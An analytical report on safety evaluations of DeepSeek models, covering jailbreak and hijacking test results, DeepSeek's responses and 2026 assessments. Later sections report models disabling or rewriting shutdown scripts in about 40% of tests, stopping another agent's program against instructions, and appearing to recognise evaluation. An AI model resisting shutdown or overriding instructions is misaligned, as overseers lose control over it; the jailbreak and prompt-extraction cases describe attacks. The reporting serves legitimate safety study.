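Chinese testers mostly got jailbreak results similar to CAISI's, which suggests that American politics did not produce the finding. Researchers at Beihang University and the Chinese security company 360 got past R1's safeguards in most of their jailbreak attempts. DeepSeek's own paper reported a jailbreak rate for unfiltered R1 not far below the rate CAISI found for the updated version.

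The hijacking result has less independent support. In the closest test, the prompt-injection test by the University of California and Cisco team, attacks worked more often on R1 than on o3-mini, but less than three times as often. That gap is in the same direction as CAISI's but much smaller.

### Private benchmarks and a single rival

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro is open to two similar objections. Outsiders can't check all of its benchmarks, and its cost comparison uses one American model.

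The first argument has some merit. V4 scored within five points of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks CAISI used, beating it on four of those. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on the other three. Two of those three are not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The third is a set of hacking challenges. CAISI tested V4 on only some of them and estimated the full score statistically. CAISI also gave its five subject areas equal weight, so the one puzzle benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. The estimate that V4 is eight months behind therefore depends a good deal on results that outsiders cannot easily reproduce.

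V4 would also show this pattern if it had learned from material resembling the public tests. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These are good precautions against bias, though they would be more convincing if another institution could run PortBench.

The second objection is weaker. CAISI said it excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding the expensive models made the comparison harder for DeepSeek. V4 was still cheaper on most benchmarks, though an agency that wanted to make it seem expensive could have found a way to do so.

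### Testers who sell the remedy

Security firms had a commercial interest in frightening results, because such results about a famous model are good advertising. Cisco sells guardrails, and many of the other firms that tested R1 also sell security products or services.

This interest is most visible in the headlines. Enkrypt AI led its announcement with R1's widest gap in harmful content, which was with o1, rather than the much narrower gap with GPT-4o. Cisco's result reached the public through articles such as *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), whose headline attaches the figure to a "Chinese AI startup." The attacks also had a 96% success rate against a Meta model, which a headline could have reported just as accurately.

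Another firm, Promptfoo, published an analysis in the same week. According to The Washington Times (2025), the firm faulted DeepSeek both for following Communist Party censorship rules and for being easy to jailbreak. Both complaints may well be true, but the first is that the model refuses too much and the second is that it refuses too little. Presenting them together gives the impression that the model is generally untrustworthy, which neither test measured.

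A reporting rule can single out one developer without anyone intending it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how often 11 chatbots repeated or failed to correct false news claims, rather than how easily they could be jailbroken. DeepSeek failed 83% of the time and came tenth, Fortune (2025) reported. The other ten chatbots were Western and one of them ranked even lower, but readers could not learn which, because NewsGuard identifies a chatbot's score only when it first adds that chatbot to the comparison.

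Commercial interest less easily explains the gap between R1 and o1-preview. A firm that wants an alarming number can choose a strong attack, a lenient grader or a rule that counts an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works, but these choices tend to raise the attack success rate for every model in the test. A company that sells guardrails for all models also gains little by making OpenAI's look safe. Cisco later published a very low single-message attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, which weakens the case for buying extra protection.

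Unpublished results could create a subtler bias. A vendor that tested R1 and found nothing remarkable would have had little reason to announce it, so the January reports may overstate how uniformly R1 failed. Academic studies are less prone to this bias, and DeepSeek's own figures are the least prone to it.

Anthropic is a special case because it competes directly with DeepSeek. Amodei gave no figures with his remark about bioweapons, so for seven months readers had only a competitor's word for it, and they were entitled to discount it. Commerce has therefore affected what the public heard about DeepSeek and when, but there is little sign that it changed the published rates.

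### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials defended DeepSeek several times in 2025, mostly in response to bans or accusations of spying. On February 6, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to reports that several countries had restricted the app by saying that China never encourages companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, according to China's international state broadcaster, CGTN (2025). Asked the same day about blocks by South Korean government departments, Guo opposed attempts to "overstretch the concept of national security," according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson* (2025).

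Four days later, Guo promoted open-source AI and objected to ideological divisions in technology while speaking about DeepSeek's success, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM on global attention and discussion* (2025). In March, after a report that the US Commerce Department had barred DeepSeek from its employees' devices, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused Washington of politicizing trade and technology, according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025). In June, the defense ministry responded more bluntly to the claim that DeepSeek was helping the military, an allegation the senators later cited to Lutnick. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the ministry's spokesman calling it a "slander and smear."

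None of these statements disputes a jailbreak rate, although the security firms had published theirs in January. All of them predate CAISI's evaluation. A reply to that evaluation from the foreign ministry, the embassy in Washington or state media is hard to find, though an official may have given one at a little-noticed briefing. The general complaint about politicization would apply to Lutnick's remarks, but it would not rebut a measurement because it identifies no flaw in one.

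Beijing does answer some technical accusations at length. In 2026 American officials accused Chinese developers of distillation, here meaning training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's commerce ministry denied this and argued that the practice is common in both countries. The foreign ministry rejected a later American intelligence advisory on the subject, as reported in The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

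The stakes may explain the difference. The commerce ministry was responding to threats of investigations and sanctions, and most of the 2025 statements also concerned bans or alleged misconduct. A bad test score carries no penalty by itself, and officials may have considered it a matter for the company.

### CAISI's change of tone, and the pressure to stop publishing

CAISI presented its later reports on Chinese models quite differently from the first. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking has no quotation from Lutnick and notes that the model is "relatively uncensored" outside Chinese. In its key findings, the May 2026 report on V4 credits DeepSeek for low costs. In July, CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and printed the developer's claims about the model's capabilities beside its own results. Its warning that safeguards can be removed applied to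 open-weight models from any country.

The political message moved to social media. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, Lutnick posted that the United States leads because it is home to "the greatest innovators and technologists the world has ever seen," according to a post on the social network Damus. The assessment was labeled preliminary. TechInformed reports that the agencies ran only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and that their overall capability estimate relied on a single benchmark. Lutnick was right that Kimi K3 was behind, and a second government's involvement makes that finding harder to dismiss as American salesmanship, though Britain is a close ally. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also set a new high mark among open-weight models, which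 Lutnick's post left out.

Meanwhile the White House was increasing its control over CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was reportedly forced out as director after four days, and that Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. It adds that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

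A more direct restriction came in June. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order calls for a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

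Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of June 26 and asked the White House to allow CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised its work on DeepSeek for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms." Hartford could cite this as support for his case, because even a defender of CAISI valued the evaluations partly for turning customers away from Chinese products.

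The reported pause fits Hartford's theory less well. If the administration regarded CAISI mainly as a way to hurt Chinese competitors, silencing it would defeat that purpose. The pause did not stop evaluations of Chinese models for long, since the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both appeared in July. If in practice the pause applied only to American models, that would be worrying, because the public would see the flaws of only one country's models even if every published report were accurate.

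### Can presentation be separated from measurement?

A reader who distrusts Lutnick can still accept most of the findings on jailbreaks and hijacking. In a later technical post on hijacking, CAISI did not mention adversaries but restated the finding he had promoted, that DeepSeek's models remain more vulnerable than leading American ones. Outsiders can also rerun much of the jailbreak work because DeepSeek's weights are public.

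Careless retelling can alter a result even when nobody has a motive to distort it. In an otherwise measured brief, Meinhardt and colleagues report that DeepSeek's models were 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking, but CAISI's figure of 12 was for hijacking. The mistake does little harm because the two ratios are about the same.

Politics is much harder to separate from measurement in the test of Chinese Communist Party narratives, because CAISI made a political choice when it decided to count only Beijing's talking points. The score may accurately measure agreement with Beijing but still be a poor measure of political bias.

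Some advocates of restrictions rely on arguments that no safety test could settle. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) holds that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that shapes it. On that view, a Chinese model that resisted every attack would still be dangerous. The position may be defensible, but it does not depend on jailbreak rates, so its supporters should not cite them as evidence for it.

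In Just Security, Remler proposes a common security standard for American and foreign models, open and closed, which would be fairer. Remler also predicts that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing. This prediction looks too sweeping, at least for hijacking, since none of the public attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked.

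## How DeepSeek responded in 2025

DeepSeek does not seem to have responded directly to any of the Western security tests of 2025. This is hard to establish because press reports often leave out whether anyone asked the company for comment. It did respond to others that year, closing an exposed database after a security firm warned about it, dealing with regulators in Italy and South Korea, and publishing a safety evaluation of R1 with a paper in *Nature*.

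### Replies to the published tests

The clearest report of DeepSeek not responding concerns Cisco's test of R1. Dyos wrote on February 2, 2025, that DeepSeek "did not immediately respond to a request for comment." That was a Sunday during China's Lunar New Year holiday, only two days after Cisco published, so the report shows little more than that DeepSeek didn't answer one reporter quickly.

Even less is known about how DeepSeek responded to most other tests. *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025) covered KELA's jailbreaks and NewsGuard's test of false news claims, but it has no comment from DeepSeek and does not mention a request for one. The same is true of the Axios report on CAISI's evaluation in September, so it is unclear whether the reporters asked DeepSeek for comment.

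One tester, Wallarm, which sells API security, did report a fix. It found a jailbreak that made DeepSeek's chatbot reveal its system prompt, the background instructions that the operator gives the model. According to SC Media's *New DeepSeek jailbreak discovered as attacks analyzed*, Wallarm's researchers said that DeepSeek had already addressed the problem. DeepSeek probably fixed it without announcing it, but the evidence is Wallarm's statement. The system prompt belongs to the hosted service, so DeepSeek may have been able to protect it without retraining the model.

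| Test | Did anyone ask or tell DeepSeek? | Reported response | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KELA, January | Meyer does not say | None | Unknown |
| NewsGuard, January | Meyer does not say | None | Unknown |
| Cisco, January | Yes, Dyos did | No immediate reply | Silence, at least for two days |
| Wallarm, early 2025 | Unclear | A fix, according to Wallarm | Probable unannounced fix |
| CAISI, September | Axios does not say | None | Unknown |
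| HiddenLayer, Unit 42, Enkrypt AI and CrowdStrike | Unclear | None known | Unknown |

Cases where it is unknown whether DeepSeek responded should not be counted as silence. The testers could resolve most of these cases by stating whether and when they contacted DeepSeek before publishing.

### The exposed database

DeepSeek's dealings with Wiz, a cloud-security firm, are much better documented. In late January 2025, Wiz researchers examined DeepSeek's publicly accessible systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. Wiz reported that the database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from January 6, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's services. A visitor could take full control of the database and, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the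 server. Wiz says it did not run intrusive queries.

DeepSeek had no public relations staff, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, so Wiz reported the exposed database to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but the database was secured within half an hour. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters it took "less than an hour", as quoted in HotHardware's *DeepSeek AI Stumbles As Sensitive User Data Is Exposed To The Web*. He added that the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

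DeepSeek had already closed the database when Wiz published its findings on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year. That speed suggests someone at the company was reading messages over the holiday.

DeepSeek apparently did not tell users that strangers could have read their chats. Neither Wiz nor Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, reports any public statement from the company about the exposure. Nolan does note that DeepSeek announced that week that it was the victim of a "large-scale malicious attack" and paused new sign-ups.

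The best-documented unannounced fix of 2025 involved an exposed database. Wiz found it open, told DeepSeek, and then found it closed. The timing makes it very unlikely that DeepSeek closed it for an unrelated reason.

### Why a server is easier to fix than a refusal

An open database does not make a model easier to manipulate, and the two problems need very different fixes, but reporters tended to treat the database and the jailbreaks as one story. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) put Wiz's discovery of the database at the top of a round-up of that week's security reports.

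A database of private chats should clearly have a password. If a researcher finds one without a password, they can describe the fault briefly, the company can confirm it quickly, and both can check that it has been fixed. Security researchers have reported such faults privately for decades, and companies know how to handle the reports.

Developers can't fix a weak refusal in one place. If DeepSeek trained R1 to resist one of KELA's jailbreaks, the same request might still succeed in other words. Developers also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. DeepSeek, for example, complained about the song lyrics in HarmBench. A company that receives a report of a 100% attack success rate learns that something is wrong with its safety training, but not what to change.

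Stricter refusals also block some good answers, a drawback that closing a database to strangers does not have. By DeepSeek's own figures, adding its filter to R1 cut unsafe answers to direct risky questions from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised outright rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. The share of answers DeepSeek counted as both safe and informative fell from 69.2% to 64.2%.

Finally, unlike its database, R1 exists in copies that DeepSeek does not control. By September 2025 people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek could publish better weights, but it could not make anyone replace the ones they had already downloaded.

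These differences explain why DeepSeek could not have fixed R1's refusals in half an hour, but not why it said nothing about them. It could have acknowledged the problem before it knew how to solve it, which would have taken much less work than retraining the model.

### Regulators in Italy and South Korea

If DeepSeek ignored security firms because they had no power over it, we would expect it to have been more forthcoming with government regulators, who could demand answers and block its app.

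DeepSeek's first test came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. Nolan reported that the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. Ireland's regulator asked for similar information. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, says that the exposed database prompted the Italian inquiry and another in Australia. That order must be wrong for Italy, because the Garante sent its questions on January 28, a day before Wiz published its findings.

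According to the Garante, the companies behind the DeepSeek app replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante judged this answer completely insufficient. On January 30 it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

That reply disputed the regulator's authority rather than its concerns. The argument was weak because the EU's privacy law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians had been able to download the app until that week.

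DeepSeek was much more cooperative in South Korea. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, sent DeepSeek questions at the end of January. In February, according to the commission, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not given enough attention to Korean privacy law when it launched the app. It also suspended new downloads on February 15, as the commission had recommended.

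The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text users typed to Volcano Engine, a cloud business affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek told the commission that it used Volcano Engine's services to improve the app, and that it had stopped sending users' text on April 10. Downloads resumed on April 28.

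A second Italian case dealt more directly with the model's behavior. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek made a binding commitment to give Italian users clearer and more prominent warnings. The commitment was a form of acknowledgement of a known weakness.

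DeepSeek did respond to legal pressure. All three regulators got a reply, and two got concessions. But the comparison with the security firms is imperfect, because the regulators also asked easier questions. Where a company sends its users' data is a matter of fact, and the company can change the destination. No regulator in these cases asked DeepSeek to explain R1's jailbreak rate or reduce it. Even in the case about false information, DeepSeek settled by improving its warnings, and nobody required it to make its model more truthful.

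The Italian privacy case also shows that regulators with legal powers did not always get a useful answer, since DeepSeek at first denied that it had to give one. South Korea's commission may have got a better response because it offered DeepSeek a way back into the app stores, while the order from Italy's Garante left the company with less to gain by cooperating. This explanation is only a guess because it rests on two privacy cases.

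### What the referees of *Nature* obtained

The most detailed account of R1's safety came from peer review, which has no legal force. On September 17, 2025, *Nature* published the DeepSeek-AI team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a peer-reviewed version of the paper that DeepSeek had first released in January. Its supplement contains the safety report that gives R1's jailbreak rates with and without DeepSeek's filter.

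Scientific American reports that DeepSeek responded to peer reviewers' comments on the paper by adding details about the model's safety and the kinds of data it was trained on, and by toning down language that made the model sound human. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks.

The referees also drew a rebuttal from DeepSeek on a different subject. OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from those models. It conceded that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them on purpose. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal "as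 convincing as what we could see in any publication." DeepSeek could evidently answer a specific accusation with a specific denial when it wanted to, or when it had to in order to publish.

*Nature* published the supplement unedited. The referees could ask for tests and question the results, but the safety figures are DeepSeek's own.

### The tests and their results

DeepSeek began with six public benchmarks. Two are HarmBench and XSTest, which also penalizes models that refuse innocent requests. The others cover plainly dangerous requests, social bias, attacks Anthropic collected in its red-teaming, and instructions a model should not follow. Higher scores indicate safer models. DeepSeek took the scores for four benchmarks from HELM, an independent leaderboard run at Stanford, and produced the scores for the other two itself.

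| Model | Average of six benchmarks | HarmBench alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72B) | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 93.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 85.9% | 35.0% |

tech360.tv summarized these results by saying that R1 and V3 scored slightly above average. That is true only with the filter. Without it, both models fall below every rival in the table.

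The 85.9% average may overstate the unfiltered model's safety. DeepSeek reports separate scores with and without the filter only for HarmBench. For the other five benchmarks, it reports one score and uses it in both averages. R1's average drops nine points without the filter only because its HarmBench score drops 54. If the filter was on for any of the other five benchmarks, the unfiltered model's true average could be lower.

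DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's usual grader, a small Llama 2 model, with GPT-4o because it found the original unreliable. The change was probably an improvement, but it is another reason not to compare these scores with Cisco's.

The company then used its own set of 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and the same 20 in English for each of 28 kinds of risk. The table shows the share of unsafe answers when DeepSeek asked the questions directly.

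| Type of risk | R1, no filter | R1 with filter | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 19.7% | 9.1% | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Illegal and criminal behavior | 28.9% | 6.6% | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| Harmful behavior | 32.5% | 13.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 16.9% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 7.5% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behavior. This is true of the filtered service but not of the downloadable model, which comes without the filter. Without it, R1 gave more unsafe answers in this category than any other model tested. This category is also the closest to what the Western firms were testing.

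DeepSeek translated the questions into 50 languages to check for weak spots outside the original language. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3% and GPT-4o 75.2%. DeepSeek called its filtered result state of the art and said the unfiltered model had a "moderate level of safety."

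The scoring rule makes both claims less impressive. A system that refused every question would score 80%. Unfiltered R1 and GPT-4o both scored below that, and R1 with the filter scored only six points above it. The test does support DeepSeek's narrower conclusion that R1's safeguards did not collapse in any language. But English and Chinese are not among the 50 languages, and DeepSeek combines the two in its main results, so the supplement cannot confirm or refute the finding by Ying and colleagues that R1 was far less safe in English than in Chinese.

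### What the filter counts as unsafe

DeepSeek calls its filter a "risk control system" and published the instructions it gives to V3, the model that reviews flagged conversations. The instructions contain 11 standards, most of which would be familiar to an American developer. These include bans on advice about making weapons, committing fraud or harming oneself.

A few of the standards in DeepSeek's filter enforce Chinese rules on information. One requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. Another forbids teaching people how to get around network restrictions, which in China would cover advice on reaching blocked foreign websites. The filter also protects against crime, and DeepSeek reports one overall rate for both purposes. An American company that followed DeepSeek's advice to build a similar filter would have to rewrite some of these standards, which DeepSeek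 says developers can do.

Under jailbreak attacks, the filter works mostly by refusing, and only about 8% of filtered R1's responses were safe answers with useful information. OpenAI's o1 had almost the same pattern. V3 did much better behind the same filter, with about 51% safe and informative answers. Without the filter, R1 almost never refused under attack, and the filter compensated for this.

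### What DeepSeek conceded

In the supplement, DeepSeek placed R1 without its filter among the "relatively unsafe models," along with GPT-4o, and acknowledged a significant gap between R1 and other models on HarmBench. It also wrote that sharing models openly brings "potential risks of misuse," and that open models face more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones because people who run them locally have no risk control system.

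DeepSeek's own results do not fit that last explanation very well. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, also an open-weight model, resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o, and unfiltered V3 did somewhat worse. R1 was the outlier, at 85.9%. DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever outside safeguards they had, which may have helped Qwen2.5. Still, by attributing the problem to open models in general, DeepSeek avoided saying that R1 was much more vulnerable than V3, which it had also released openly.

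Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) described open models like R1 and Qwen2.5 as vulnerable because users could remove their built-in safety controls. DeepSeek had instead warned about people who run the weights exactly as released, without adding a filter.

Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, told reporters that the paper gave more "granular" details of DeepSeek's testing, according to tech360.tv. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a critic of the study, objects that the main text describes the training data in a single sentence. Both are right, because the safety report was a large step forward from what DeepSeek had published before but still didn't let outsiders check why R1 was so easy to jailbreak.

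### Does the paper answer the Western findings?

The paper comes closest to answering Cisco's evaluation. Cisco and DeepSeek both used HarmBench, and DeepSeek's complaint about copyright requests partly rebuts Cisco's findings because it disputes what the benchmark counts as harmful. But the safety report does not name any of the security firms that had tested R1, or discuss their methods or figures.

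DeepSeek's Nature paper came out before the CAISI and CrowdStrike evaluations, so it could not have addressed them. It also contains no results that bear on their most distinctive findings, because none of DeepSeek's tests measured agent hijacking or checked whether R1 wrote worse code for customers Beijing disapproves of. On jailbreaks, DeepSeek had in effect conceded CAISI's point two weeks before CAISI published.

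The safety report was also late. By September, DeepSeek had replaced R1 twice in its API, and the supplement has no safety results for the newer models. The report was most useful to people who still ran the original weights, and its advice to them was to build a filter.

DeepSeek's response is best described as acknowledging the weakness but not the people who had reported it. The company publicly released a figure nearly as bad as its critics', so it is hard to accuse it of hiding the problem. It did not promise to retrain R1. The closest it came was to say that its results on discrimination and harmful behavior encouraged it to pay more attention to those two categories in future work. That remark did not cover jailbreaks, where R1 had done worst.

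## How DeepSeek responded in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The table of contents of its technical report lists no safety section. In October, when a Chinese group published safety tests of a newer model, the company had no immediate comment. Its approach seemed to change in late November, when a Beijing consultancy published a safety assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had paid for. About a week later, DeepSeek published rules for deciding which of its models the public may download.

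### What DeepSeek published with V4

The contents page of DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists no safety evaluation, so any safety results would have to be in a section with another name. The report has chapters on the model's design, the computing systems behind it, its training and its benchmark scores. DeepSeek also tested V4 on practical work, including Chinese writing, search, office tasks and coding.

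R1's safety report came out of peer review, eight months after the model's release. DeepSeek published V4's report without peer review, so no referee could ask for a safety report. CAISI evaluated V4 a week after its release but covered only capability and cost, so its evaluation did not supply the missing safety results.

DeepSeek published some unflattering comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's reasoning roughly three to six months behind the best closed models and rates it slightly worse than them at agent tasks. According to the report, DeepSeek first trained separate expert models in areas "such as mathematics, coding, agent, and instruction following," and then trained a single model to learn from all of them. Safety is not among the areas named, but they are only examples, so V4 may still have had safety training.

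In August DeepSeek promoted the general release of V4 Pro on its performance. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports that the company's website briefly carried a note describing the model as having "significantly improved agentic capabilities". *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a page by the model-hosting company FriendliAI, has a longer introduction that appears to be DeepSeek's own. It calls the model "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available", immediately followed by a table of benchmarks.

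### Fangcun's test of V4.1 Flash

Meanwhile, FAR.AI, an American research group, found that V4 Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle across high-risk areas, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing organization whose core members come from Tsinghua University, then tested the smaller V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations on the version DeepSeek released on October 17. Fangcun, which describes itself as an independent safety tester, used DeepSeek's public API and said it had received no money, free computing or special access from the company.

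Most of the Western tests of 2025 measured whether a model would obey someone it should refuse. Fangcun focused more on how an agent behaves during a legitimate task, checking whether it would go beyond its user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

After a warning that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun's researchers attributed the behavior to a drive to finish the task. The two figures fit that explanation, since a model that put staying on above everything else would presumably have ignored the instruction more often.

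This is fairly good news for companies that run the model themselves, because they can write such an instruction without DeepSeek's help. Still, 2% is one test in 50, and instructions did not always work. In a separate long-running task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it. AsiaOne describes a single case and gives no rate, so this shows that the model can ignore a plain instruction but not how often it does.

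Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. The testing ran from October 4 to October 25, but Fangcun had the new version for at most nine of those days.

The group warned that the model often appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. That matters more than usual because the model was so widely used. By Fangcun's account, in the week after its release it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there.

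DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. As with Cisco's test in 2025, this shows only that the company did not answer a reporter quickly. The article appeared just 11 days after the model's release and three days after Fangcun finished testing.

### How Concordia tested V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned the next assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia is a Beijing consultancy that advises on AI safety and runs a public platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models.

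Concordia AI says it was responsible for the whole evaluation, from writing the tests to interpreting the results. It also says that DeepSeek had no say over the findings and that Concordia's fee, agreed beforehand, did not depend on them. Stan, citing a report in the *South China Morning Post*, adds that DeepSeek had agreed to these limits on its role. If both sides kept to the agreement, DeepSeek could not have stopped publication had it disliked the results.

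The full report runs to 84 pages and covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured capability (what the model can do), thirteen measured propensity (what it tends to do when it has the chance), and seven measured how well its safeguards withstood attack. A single safety score would obscure these differences, since a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so, or may refuse most dangerous requests until someone finds the right wording.

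The evaluations covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the August model with the April preview and with three rivals: GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GPT 5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Including the April preview let the same tester measure how DeepSeek's model had changed.

Concordia also tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. It worked entirely through an API, so "without guardrails" probably means that the provider's filter was off. The result without guardrails should be close to what a company would get if it downloaded V4 Pro and added no protection. In 2025, CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models only without a filter.

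### What Concordia found

V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. Concordia AI was most concerned about misuse for cyberattacks and in biology.

| Risk area | What the model could or would do | Limits and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Help users find and exploit vulnerabilities | Could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
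| Biology | Beat human baselines on some benchmarks; might help with laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences | The tests do not show that it could help with every stage of making a weapon |
| Chemistry | Show substantial knowledge | Behind the best models tested on advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Avoid persuasion on harmful topics much more often than the April version | Still clearly worse at this than the other models |
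| Loss of control | Rewrite shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

The biology caveat comes from Le Monde Informatique, which also reports that V4 Pro struggled with complex attacks that required many steps.

Concordia AI concluded that safety had improved substantially since April. Some of the improvement came from the August model being worse at covert manipulation. Its attempts were easier to spot than its predecessor's, which makes it less dangerous but not better behaved. Its greater reluctance to persuade people on harmful topics is better evidence that its behavior improved.

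The improvement did not hold up well under attack. When Concordia used adaptive jailbreaks, which change in response to how the model reacts, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore undo much of the model's safety training. These drops are not attack success rates, so they can't be compared with the 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528.

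Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If the 40-to-65-point falls are those of the unguarded model, the guardrails recovered at least 70% of the loss in biology but less than half in the area where they helped least. A customer of the guarded service is therefore much better protected than someone running the weights without guardrails, though the difference depends on the kind of harm.

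Concordia AI also wrote that V4 Pro with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That comparison is fair only if the other models had guardrails too. Otherwise it favors DeepSeek through the same kind of mismatch that made some of the 2025 studies hard to interpret.

Guardrails cut the rate at which V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts from 40% to 12%. This is a little surprising, because the filter DeepSeek described for R1 looked for risky keywords in the user's message, and a user whose agent resists being shut down may have written nothing suspicious. The newer guardrail may work differently. In November, DeepSeek added a review setting to its API that checks the model's output as well as its input, but Concordia may have tested a different filter.

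The 40% is close to Fangcun's 39%, though this may be a coincidence because the two groups tested different models, perhaps in different scenarios. But both found that a recent DeepSeek model often interferes with its own shutdown if nothing prevents it. A direct instruction in Fangcun's test lowered the rate more than the guardrails in Concordia's test did. Developers building agents on either model would be wise to include such an instruction.

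### Concordia's cautions

Concordia AI checked its logs for signs that V4 Pro had seen benchmark questions during training or found an unintended shortcut to the answer, either of which would make it look more capable than it is. It also checked whether the model had refused to attempt dangerous tasks, which would make it look less capable.

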